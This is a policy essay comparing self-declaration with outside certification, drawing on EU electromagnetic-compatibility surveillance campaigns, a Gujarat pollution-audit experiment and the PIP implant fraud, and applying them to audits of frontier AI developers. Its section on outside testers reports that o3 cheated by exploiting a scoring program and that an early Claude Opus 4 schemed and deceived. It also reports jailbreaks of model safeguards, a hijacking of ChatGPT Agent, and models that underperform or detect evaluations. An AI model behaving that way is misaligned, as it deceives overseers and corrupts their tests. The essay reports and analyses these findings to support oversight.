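In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that having to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology.

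In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and certify for themselves that they follow it, which is close to a declaration of conformity. It opposed rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to exclude outside assessors, who can also use current methods.

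Both companies would have to wait for any approval the law required, so they are hardly neutral, and neither are the electrical manufacturers who praise Module A. Better evidence comes from people who bought the products and measured them.

### Fourteen rounds of testing

The national authorities that enforce EMC law cooperate in a group called EMC ADCO. Every year or two the group chooses one kind of product, and any authority that wants to take part obtains samples and tests them at its own expense.

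In the campaign on USB hubs, 14 authorities assessed 78 models, priced from €1.82 to €189.99, between July 2021 and March 2022. They looked for the CE marking and asked for the declaration of conformity and, for 29 hubs, the technical documentation. They then measured emissions against the limits in the harmonised standard named in the maker's declaration. A single reading over the limit counted as a failure. According to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022), 49 of the 78 hubs met the limits, and 37 complied overall.

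The table shows all 14 campaigns up to that one. The older figures come from *Radijo įrenginių ir elektrinių bei elektroninių aparatų rinkos priežiūra* (2022), a presentation by RRT, Lithuania's communications regulator. "Complied overall" means a product both met the emissions limits and had its paperwork in order.

| Product | Years | Number assessed | Met emissions limits | Complied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
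| Energy-saving lamps | 2004–05 | 555 (174 types) | 77% | no figure |
| Power tools | 2007–08 | 405 | 80% | 50% |
| Home entertainment electronics | 2009–10 | 159 | 50% | 34% |
| LED lighting | 2011 | 168 | 62% | 17% |
| Switching power supplies | 2012–13 | 136 | 56% | 24% |
| Solar panel inverters | 2014 | 55 | 33% | 9% |
| LED floodlights | 2016–17 | 82 | 41% | 2% |
| Induction hobs | 2016–17 | 49 | 69% | 51% |
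| E-cigarettes | 2017 | 76 | 100% | 36% |
| Powerline adapters | 2018 | 46 | 21% | 17% |
| Solar panel inverters | 2019 | 12 | 25% | 8% |
| LED lighting | 2019–20 | 97 | 75% | 40% |
| Microwave ovens | 2020–21 | 62 | 79% | 61% |
| USB hubs | 2021–22 | 78 | 63% | 47% |

In eight of the 14 campaigns, more than a third of the products exceeded the emissions limits. Only induction hobs and microwave ovens had an overall rate above one half. (EMC ADCO's *Report on the 13th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021) gives 68% for the ovens in one place and 61% elsewhere.)

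Authorities have retested two kinds of product, with different results. The share of LED lighting that met the emissions requirements rose from 62% in 2011 to 75% in 2019–20, and the share that complied overall rose from 17% to 40%. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020) attributes the improvement to companies taking the rules more seriously, though fewer countries took part the second time and the mix of lamps may have differed.

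Solar inverters, which turn the direct current from a panel into mains current, did not improve. Only 3 of 12 (25%) met the limits in 2019, compared with 33% five years earlier, according to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 11th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020). That difference is too small to show a decline, because one more pass would have cancelled it. But most of the inverters tested failed in both campaigns, which is hard to attribute to chance.

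The next campaign, in 2023, covered household kitchen appliances, and the European Commission published its *Report on the 15th joint cross-border EMC market surveillance campaign* (2024) the following May. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *CTIA inspected kitchen appliances* (2023) reports no violations among eight products, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if a quarter of all kitchen appliances broke the rules, eight picked at random would all comply about one time in ten. Romania's regulator ANCOM (2025) planned laboratory tests of vacuum cleaners in the first half of 2025 for another joint campaign.

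The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (June 2026) reports the most recent large test. Of 88 toys, 53 (60%) failed EU standards on interference, and 71 failed when paperwork was also counted. The toys contain radios, so they fall under a neighbouring law, the Radio Equipment Directive, and are not in the table. The results suggest that interference from cheap electronics is still a problem. RRT found a similar gap in failure rates between the two laws in 2021, when 7 of 30 types of electrical apparatus failed its technical checks under the EMC directive and 21 of 30 types of radio equipment failed under radio law.

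### What the failure rates leave out

Authorities tend to choose products they already suspect, so the table does not show that a third or more of Europe's electrical goods break the emissions rules. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 5th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2015) explains, for example, that they picked laptop power supplies because they had identified them as a source of radio interference across Europe. Within each kind of product, they try to cover all prices and origins. The failure rate among the hubs tested may therefore be a fair estimate for all hubs, but it is weak evidence about washing machines. The JAHARP2020-2 (2023) newsletter, from a separate joint action on product safety, warns that results from targeted sampling give no statistically valid picture of the whole market.

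The authorities also compared each reading with the limit without allowing for measurement uncertainty. Since the same product can pass in one laboratory and fail in another, some of the products that failed were probably very close to the limit.

Interpreting the overall rate takes even more care, because it includes trivial faults. A hub could fail because its CE marking was too small or its manual was in the wrong language. All 76 e-cigarettes met the emissions limits, yet only 36% complied overall, so every failure in that campaign was due to paperwork. The overall rate for LED floodlights was 2% because that campaign also tested electrical safety, and few of the lamps passed. The emissions column is the better guide to whether declarations are true.

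But the campaigns can also overstate compliance, because they mostly test emissions and leave immunity tests optional. When authorities tested the immunity of 30 LED lamps, 27 passed, but there are too few such results to say much about other products.

A product can also meet every limit and still interfere with nearby devices. Microwave ovens heat food with waves at about 2.45 gigahertz, in a band that Wi-Fi also uses, and the harmonised standard sets no emissions limit there. EMC ADCO reports measurements on 26 ovens in this band at a distance of three metres. The average was 52 decibels above the limit for nearby frequencies, or about 400 times the field strength that limit allows. This did not affect the ovens' results because that limit does not apply in the band. The authorities asked the standards bodies to consider setting a limit there.

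The results do not separate products that a notified body examined from those the maker assessed alone, which is their most important limitation for choosing between self-declaration and certification. Few makers use a notified body, so nearly all the products that failed had presumably gone through Module A. But without a comparison group, the results cannot show whether products examined by a notified body fail less often, and notified bodies make mistakes too.

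### What a correct declaration is worth

For USB hubs, the paperwork helped distinguish products that met the emissions limits from those that didn't, which is useful to an authority that cannot test everything. Of the 44 hubs with a correct declaration, 37 (84%) met the limits, compared with only 6 of the 20 with a faulty declaration and 5 of the 13 for which the authorities could obtain no declaration.

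If the authorities had been able to test only 33 hubs and had chosen those with faulty or missing declarations, they would have found 22 of the 29 failures while testing fewer than half of the hubs. Price would not have helped them choose, because EMC ADCO found no correlation between what a hub cost and whether it complied.

A correct form does not itself reduce interference. The link probably exists because a company careful enough to date its list of standards and print its address is also careful about filters. If so, a correct declaration is informative only while companies that are careless about interference are also careless about paperwork, and it should become less informative as they learn to copy a good one.

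The LED lamps of 2019–20 also support this. Of the 13 with faulty declarations, 11 met the limits, a higher rate than the 48 of 62 with correct ones. An authority that tested only the lamps with faulty or missing declarations would have found 10 of the 24 failures, hardly more than if it had chosen the same number of lamps at random.

Powerline adapters, which carry internet traffic through a home's electrical wiring, are the most striking case. In EMC ADCO's *Report on the 10th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2018), all 46 adapters had a correct CE marking and 40 had a faultless declaration. Only 9 of the 43 with valid emissions tests met the limits. (The authorities added that the standard does not specify one of the test methods precisely enough, so laboratories may disagree about some of these failures.)

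Adding up the six campaigns from the power supplies onwards for which EMC ADCO compares declarations with test results gives a rough overall picture:

| Declaration of conformity | Products | Met emissions limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 261 | 182 (70%) |
| Available but faulty | 82 | 36 (44%) |
| Not available | 69 | 32 (46%) |

The total mixes very different products, and one or two of the original counts are off by one. Three in ten products with a faultless declaration exceeded the limits, which is the closest figure in the EMC record to a rate of false declarations. Some of those makers may have been honestly mistaken, and the authorities had reason to check all of these products, but false declarations are clearly not rare among suspect goods.

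An authority can learn less from the CE marking than from the declaration. All 136 laptop power supplies had the marking, but only 75 of the 134 tested met the emissions limits, so in that sample its presence did not help identify which supplies complied. Its shape was a little more informative, though few shoppers would know the correct proportions. Of the 17 supplies with a badly drawn or undersized marking, 5 passed, compared with 70 of the other 119.

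### Whether anyone catches a false declaration

Self-declaration could work despite a fair number of false declarations if makers expected authorities to find them. Makers of most electrical goods have little reason to expect that. The USB hub campaign took 14 authorities nine months and covered 78 models. The second campaign on solar inverters came five years after the first, and for LED lighting the gap was eight years.

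The volume of parcels from online shops makes enforcement harder. A speaker at a forum recorded in EFM's *Promoting Competitiveness by Reinforcing EU Market Surveillance System* (2025) said that the EU imported 4.6 billion items in 2024, and described a surge of cheap and often non-compliant goods. The speaker added that authorities inspect only 82 items in a million, which would be about 377,000 inspections a year across all product rules. The chance that someone checks a given product model is higher, since inspecting one item can expose a fault in thousands of identical ones, but it is probably still low enough for a careless seller to ignore.

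Authorities often act when they inspect products. According to RRT (2024), the Lithuanian regulator's laboratory tested 50 types of electrical and electronic apparatus in 2023, and 14 came off the market. After the toy tests, authorities banned the sale of 22 products and asked the companies behind seven others to change or improve them, with investigations still under way. Authorities therefore seem to have adequate powers but to carry out too few inspections.

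Stakeholders told the European Commission much the same, complaining that countries differ widely in how many inspections they carry out, and that some rely too heavily on documents and seldom examine the product itself. An inspector who read only the powerline adapters' declarations would have passed 40 of 46 and missed problems with the products themselves.

They also worried about small parcels sent directly from foreign sellers, which are much harder to check than a container. Customers can't be expected to screen out non-compliant products themselves. They cannot tell from a product page whether a device will cause interference, and stakeholders thought most people would buy on price even if they knew.

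### Two verdicts on the same directive

For its evaluation, the Commission surveyed companies, authorities, laboratories and other specialists on whether the directive had reduced interference, and 78% of the 299 who answered the question found it effective. But in a public consultation, 40% of 848 respondents found it ineffective.

Both groups have an obvious slant. Industry supplied 56% of responses to the specialist survey, and companies like a law that lets them assess their own products. The public consultation drew many radio amateurs, whose associations had organised a response, and 59% of replies came from Germany. The radio amateurs' group gave 129 of the 339 negative answers. Another 184 came from people who described themselves as users of electrical equipment, and the Commission thought many of these were radio amateurs too.

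The amateurs should not be dismissed for being organised. They listen for weak signals, so they notice interference that most people never hear, and the law expressly protects their reception. But they are not typical users, and a directive could fail them while working well enough for everyone else. Many said the interference had worsened over the past decade, partly because the noise from so many devices now adds up.

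Companies and trade associations replied that complaints about malfunctioning equipment do not appear to have increased, even though people own far more of it. This is some evidence that the harm is modest, but it is limited because a person with a buzzing radio may not know that a neighbour's lamp is the cause, and so may not know whom to complain about. The Commission concedes that, apart from the campaigns, nobody measures interference systematically.

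If the EMC regime can work despite false declarations because each one does little damage, its record is a poor argument for self-declaration where a single false declaration could cause serious damage.

### Whether AI developers keep their own promises

AI has no equivalent of the EMC campaigns, in which authorities regularly buy a range of products and check each against its declaration. The nearest substitute is the record of how well developers have kept their public promises.

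The most systematic count is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme, then graded 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

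A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights well but publish nothing about it. Companies with a zero resemble the makers of the 13 hubs without a declaration. Some of those hubs turned out to be fine, but the authorities had to test them to find out.

Three cases from 2025 show how companies can fall short of their safety promises. Google had promised to publish safety reports for significant new models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for about three weeks before Google published the first report on it. Google said the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report of its own, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft safety framework in February and said it would revise the draft within three months, but did not publish the new version until August.

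None of these lapses shows that a model was dangerous, but in the first two the developer decided for itself whether its promise applied. The hub's engineer has less discretion, because the directive defines which products it covers.

Developers can also change what they have promised. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable given the competition, and OpenAI promised to announce any such change. But a hub maker cannot raise its own emissions limit because a competitor's hub emits more interference.

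California's SB 53 now gives such frameworks legal force. The first dispute came soon after, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a framework that OpenAI had written and could rewrite.

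Almost all of this evidence concerns missing, late or disputed documents, so it corresponds to the paperwork checks in an EMC campaign. The adapters and e-cigarettes show that paperwork can be a poor guide to performance in either direction. Nobody has a figure for AI like the 30% of correctly declared products that failed testing, and the true rate of misleading safety reports could be much lower than that, or higher.

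### Few developers, all easy to find

One large reason to expect self-declaration to work better for frontier AI than for USB hubs is that frontier AI developers are easier to identify. EMC authorities often struggle to find out who made a product. In the hub campaign, 12 of 64 products lacked a proper name and address for the manufacturer. A seller of €1.82 hubs can disappear after a failed test and return under another brand.

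Frontier developers cannot do this. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and journalists, rivals and watchdog groups read their safety reports on the day of release. Outsiders noticed the missing Gemini report within days. An authority could examine every major release from every large developer instead of sampling. Each developer would also know that the same authority would examine its next model, which is a much stronger incentive than a campaign every five or eight years.

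This advantage is greatest for paperwork, because anyone can see that a report is missing. Checking whether a report is true takes skilled staff, computing power and often the developer's cooperation. An EMC laboratory, by contrast, can buy a hub in a shop and measure it in a few days without the maker's help.

Having few developers may also make it harder to punish the ones that fail. Banning 22 toys inconveniences a few importers, but withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work would disrupt all of them, and the developer knows the authority is aware of this. The authority might well settle for a promise to do better. A false statement would then be easier to catch than in the market for hubs, but the developer would perhaps face no greater penalty for making it.

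## The case for certification by an outside body, and how well such bodies perform

An authority that finds a USB hub breaking the interference rules can order it off the market, and the harm is usually limited to minor radio interference. Supporters of outside certification think a frontier AI system could do much more harm before anyone withdrew it, so they want someone other than the developer to assess it before release. Their case depends on outside assessors catching problems that developers miss. Assessors in other industries have a mixed record, and how well they perform seems to depend largely on who hires them and what they can examine.

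### Why a developer's own judgement may not be enough

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 50 tasks that a computer criminal would need to carry out. The model completes 22, and the previous model completed 12. The developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards if a model gives criminals "significant" help. Someone has to decide whether completing 22 tasks shows significant help, whether the model would have scored higher with better software around it, and whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Each question has a reasonable answer that would allow the launch to go ahead. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the people deciding have a strong reason to prefer those answers, and they can give them without lying.

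An outside assessor would face the same questions but would not lose customers if the release were delayed. It might also have tested other companies' models and know how 22 compares. An EMC engineer needs this kind of help much less, because she can check her reading against a published limit.

The people harmed by a mistake may have no dealings with the developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients cannot protest by cancelling a subscription. A neighbour whose radio buzzes because of someone else's appliance is in the same position, but has much less to lose.

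The argument that a check before release is the last chance to prevent harm is strongest for downloadable models, because anyone can copy the published files and no authority can recall the copies. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can add a safeguard or switch the model off quickly, although it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. A certificate issued at release comes too late to prevent earlier theft from the company's servers, or damage the model causes while the company's own staff are using it. Some advocates of outside assessment therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

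### Who wants outside audits, and of what

In the United States, several bills in 2025 would have made outside assessment compulsory. A July draft of California's SB 53 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Legislators dropped this requirement before they passed the law in September. Michigan's House Bill 4668 also called for a yearly audit against the developer's own protocol. Neither bill required the auditor to judge whether the developer's commitments were strong enough.

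A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 went much further. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, so the government would examine the model itself and rely much less on the company's promises.

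The most detailed proposal comes from a research paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026). It sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Auditors would use non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover released products, the internal use of models, information security and how the developer makes safety decisions.

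The paper makes the modest recommendation that all frontier AI meet at least the lowest level. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), this level resembles the external evaluations that leading laboratories already arrange, with some outside testing but limited access. Developers that already work with outside testers might only have to continue doing so, but those that use none would have to start. The paper is not a draft law, and insurers, investors or large customers could also use the levels if they want assurance before they deal with a developer.

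Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit he launched alongside the paper. In a conversation with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, he argued for auditing organisations instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). They also discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions only during them. A developer that expected an evaluation could likewise prepare its model for it.

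AVERI has raised $7.5 million and wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and employees of leading AI companies. An insurer would benefit if reliable audits became common, since it could use them to set prices. If anything, an insurer should want strict audits, so this interest does not obviously bias AVERI towards lenient ones.

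### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes outside auditors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the boiler smoke and waste water, and writes a report.

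The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite the scheme's sensible safeguards. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 factories, most of them in textiles, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

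- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
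- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The less accurate half received 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit and the more accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, to find out how accurate ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges' back-checks put the figure at 41%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A narrow pass probably attracts less attention than a suspiciously clean result.

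Low fees help explain this. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

Across all pollutants, 29% of all readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The share is higher among only those readings that showed compliance. About 84% of the audit readings did so, compared with 56% of the back-checks, so at least a third of the favourable audit readings were wrong if the back-checks are right. This is no better than the result of the EMC campaigns, in which 30% of products with a faultless declaration exceeded the emissions limits. The comparison is loose because one figure counts readings and the other counts products that authorities had reason to suspect. But it gives no reason to think that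 an outside auditor hired by the company is more truthful than the company.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, and they reported compliance less often at the factories assigned to them under the new one. Their staff and skills were the same in both places, so the difference must come from their incentives to report honestly rather than from better auditors moving to the new system.

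Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But the researchers give good reasons to believe those readings, including the factories' past violations.

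Honest reports could change behaviour because the regulator had the power to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably achieve less if the worst consequence was embarrassment.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but that part was not randomised. A back-check works only if a second team can measure the same thing and expect a similar answer, and the experiment does not show whether AI evaluations are repeatable enough for that.

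### The breast implants that passed

European notified bodies are much more substantial organisations than Gujarati audit firms and face stricter rules under EU law, but one of the best-known failed to notice a fraud that lasted more than seven years.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997. In October 2002, PIP began filling many of its implants with an unapproved industrial silicone instead of the NuSil medical gel named in the design file. TÜV Rheinland certified the design in March 2004, well over a year after the fraud began. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the substitution when they visited the factory in March 2010. French health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could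 cause inflammation.

This procedure was much stricter than a type examination under EMC law. The notified body had to audit the quality system, visit the factory, examine the design file and return periodically. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies is similar. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that it largely mirrors Module H1 of the EU's 2008 framework, which combines approval of a quality system with examination of a design.

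According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected business records or ordered an examination of the implants. (The court took these facts from the German judges who had referred the case. French judges found that the auditors had at least checked PIP's purchasing department.)

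The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, recounts that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004. It made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil, so anyone who compared the gel bought with the implants made would have seen that something was wrong.

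PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard an audit was coming. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and that asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed it.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it and everyone else with extensive false documentation, and that French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim. It says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. In court, it also argued that PIP bought many raw materials for many products, so matching one gel to one type of implant would have been laborious and made sense only if somebody already suspected a problem.

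The Court of Justice accepted much of this. It held that the medical devices directive then in force gave notified bodies no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had a duty to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

The weakness of this rule is that an assessor who does not look at the records will seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to look. The French judges avoided this problem because the auditors had already been in the purchasing department. The judges considered the missing gel an obvious anomaly that the auditors should have noticed in November 2004 and followed up with a surprise visit.

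The Medical Device Regulation, which has since replaced the old directive, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and to test samples or check the production process during the visit. EMC law has no such rule, so if a company quietly left the ferrite out of a certified USB hub, the assessor would be even less likely to notice than TÜV Rheinland was in its case.

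### What outside testers of AI have found

Government institutes in Britain and the United States, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested frontier models since 2024, usually under voluntary agreements with the developers. A few private organisations do similar work. In the best-known tests of 2024 and 2025, outside testers found real problems but rarely had the power to delay a release.

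The two institutes published their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the report appeared, and the institutes did not say whether it should have.

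A common complaint is that outside testers get too little time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. METR warned that it had worked quickly and with only simple software around the model, so o3 might be capable of more than its tests showed. It also found that the model cheated in 1–2% of attempts, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. OpenAI released the model on schedule. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4.

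Access improved later that year. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning (the working notes it writes before answering) and gave written answers to a list of questions about how it had trained the model. Such access lets an evaluator check whether a model is deliberately underperforming or has noticed that it is being tested. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, whereas an auditor in Gujarat sent its findings to the regulator without asking the factory for permission.

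Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deception by AI models, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model in May 2025. It agreed with Apollo about the early version but said that further training had largely fixed the problem by the time of release. Perhaps an outside check ought to work this way, with the tester finding a problem and the developer repairing it and reporting it publicly, but Anthropic itself judged whether the repair had succeeded.

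The clearest changes have been to safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic described how the British and American institutes had attacked the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic had given them early versions of the filters, internal documentation and a model with its restrictions removed. One of the weaknesses they found led Anthropic to redesign the filters' architecture instead of just patching it.

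OpenAI reported similar benefits. British testers sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. American testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, by combining two ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model. OpenAI's own engineers had at first thought the flaws could not be exploited. The company fixed the problem within one business day, but the product was already on the market.

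Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from the developers, or from testers who need the developers' goodwill. A company is more likely to describe a fault it has fixed than one it decided not to fix. Even so, the examples suggest that outside testing is worthwhile. The testers with deeper access found faults in safeguards that the developer's staff had missed, and a successful attack on a safeguard is hard to explain away. Results about a model's general capabilities were more open to interpretation and had less visible effect on its release.

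### Who chooses, who pays and who lets the assessor in

In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful once factories could no longer choose or dismiss them. The EU's independence rules for notified bodies still let a manufacturer switch to a different body the next year. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have made the same criticism of the AI Act, because it entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

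The EU responds by having a national accreditation body, acting as a public authority, check that the private assessors are competent. (Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body.) Accreditation can remove incompetent assessors, but it probably does less about competent ones who are reluctant to annoy a client.

A public authority could instead assign assessors to frontier developers, as the Commission will for the few AI systems whose certification the AI Office oversees. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can do the work and each new team would need time to learn a developer's systems. Rotating assessors every two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

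Developers could still bear the cost by paying a levy into a common fund. In Gujarat, the reformed audits cost 21,000 rupees (about $420) more than factories were used to paying, plus the cost of the back-checks. For a frontier developer, even several million dollars a year would be a small expense.

Evaluators need more than financial independence from developers. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to provide models before release, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to provide its next model. Control over access therefore gives a developer much the same influence over an evaluator that paying the fee gave a factory over its auditor. A legal right of access would remove that influence, and no other remedy is obvious.

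The PIP case suggests that the right should cover more than the prepared file, since an assessor who sees only that file, on an agreed date, will struggle to catch a company that is hiding something. For an AI developer, the equivalents of PIP's purchasing records might be the logs of its internal tests, including runs left out of its safety report, and the messages in which staff discussed whether to launch. The assessor should also be able to choose some of these records itself and visit without warning.

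Wider access increases the risk of theft, because every additional person who can reach a model's weights is another person from whom someone could steal them. Assessors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's premises and on its computers. They then depend on the developer's equipment, so they would need some way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers will get.

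Liability is the least settled of these conditions. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, which left its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as an obvious target for claims. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Two German courts rejected her claim, partly on the ground that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients. The Court of Justice held that it was, but left national law to determine when a negligent notified body must compensate them.

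French courts have been more favourable to patients. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but it cancelled the order for compensation because the lower court had blamed the certifier for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent the case to another court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two further French decisions, from 2024, that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections that the circumstances called for. Patients were still unsure who would pay them more than 13 years after the fraud came to light.

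An assessor that faces no liability has less reason to examine a model carefully, but one that faces unlimited liability for a catastrophe may not find insurance and may refuse to assess the most dangerous models. A fixed cap would probably work better, with full liability only for an assessor that knowingly signed a false report. The developer should still bear most of the liability, because it can afford to and it decided to release the model.

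### Whether there are enough assessors

A common objection to compulsory certification is that too few people could do it competently. This became a serious problem for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation made assessment stricter and required manufacturers to replace their old certificates, but not enough notified bodies were ready. The European Union's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023) acknowledges that their overall capacity was "still not sufficient" and warns of device shortages. Legislators postponed the deadlines from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.

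Certification of medical devices is still slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 52 notified bodies for medical devices in February 2026. They had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates since they began work under the new rules. Only part of the difference is a backlog, because the applications include 9,724 to change existing certificates, as well as some that were refused or withdrawn.

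Of the bodies that had issued a new certificate covering only a quality system, 62% said it took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract. For certificates that also covered a product, 92% said it took 13 months or more. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* mentions a study for the European Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their range of products to cope with the complexity of the rules.

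A frontier model would be obsolete by the end of an 18-month wait for a certificate. Worse, few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and AI companies can usually pay them more than an auditor can.

But a shortage of assessors does not explain all the delay for medical devices. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of the applications they received complete. When they gave reasons for refusing an application, they cited their own lack of resources in about 6% of cases, and much more often said that it was incomplete or outside the body's remit. (An overloaded body might also sign the contract and then work slowly, which the refusals would not reveal.)

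The supply of certification has also grown in response to demand. The institute's figures imply that notified bodies issued about 3,600 certificates in the year to October 2023 and about 7,000 in the year to October 2025, although some bodies changed how they counted. A legal requirement gave companies a reason to hire and train assessors. AI evaluators have had no assurance of demand, because developers can stop inviting them at any time.

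There are also very few frontier models by comparison. Suppose ten developers each release six important models a year, and each assessment takes eight people six weeks. That is 2,880 person-weeks, or a little over 60 full-time staff. The actual number of staff would be higher, because releases come in bursts and each team needs several kinds of specialist, but several hundred people could probably do the work.

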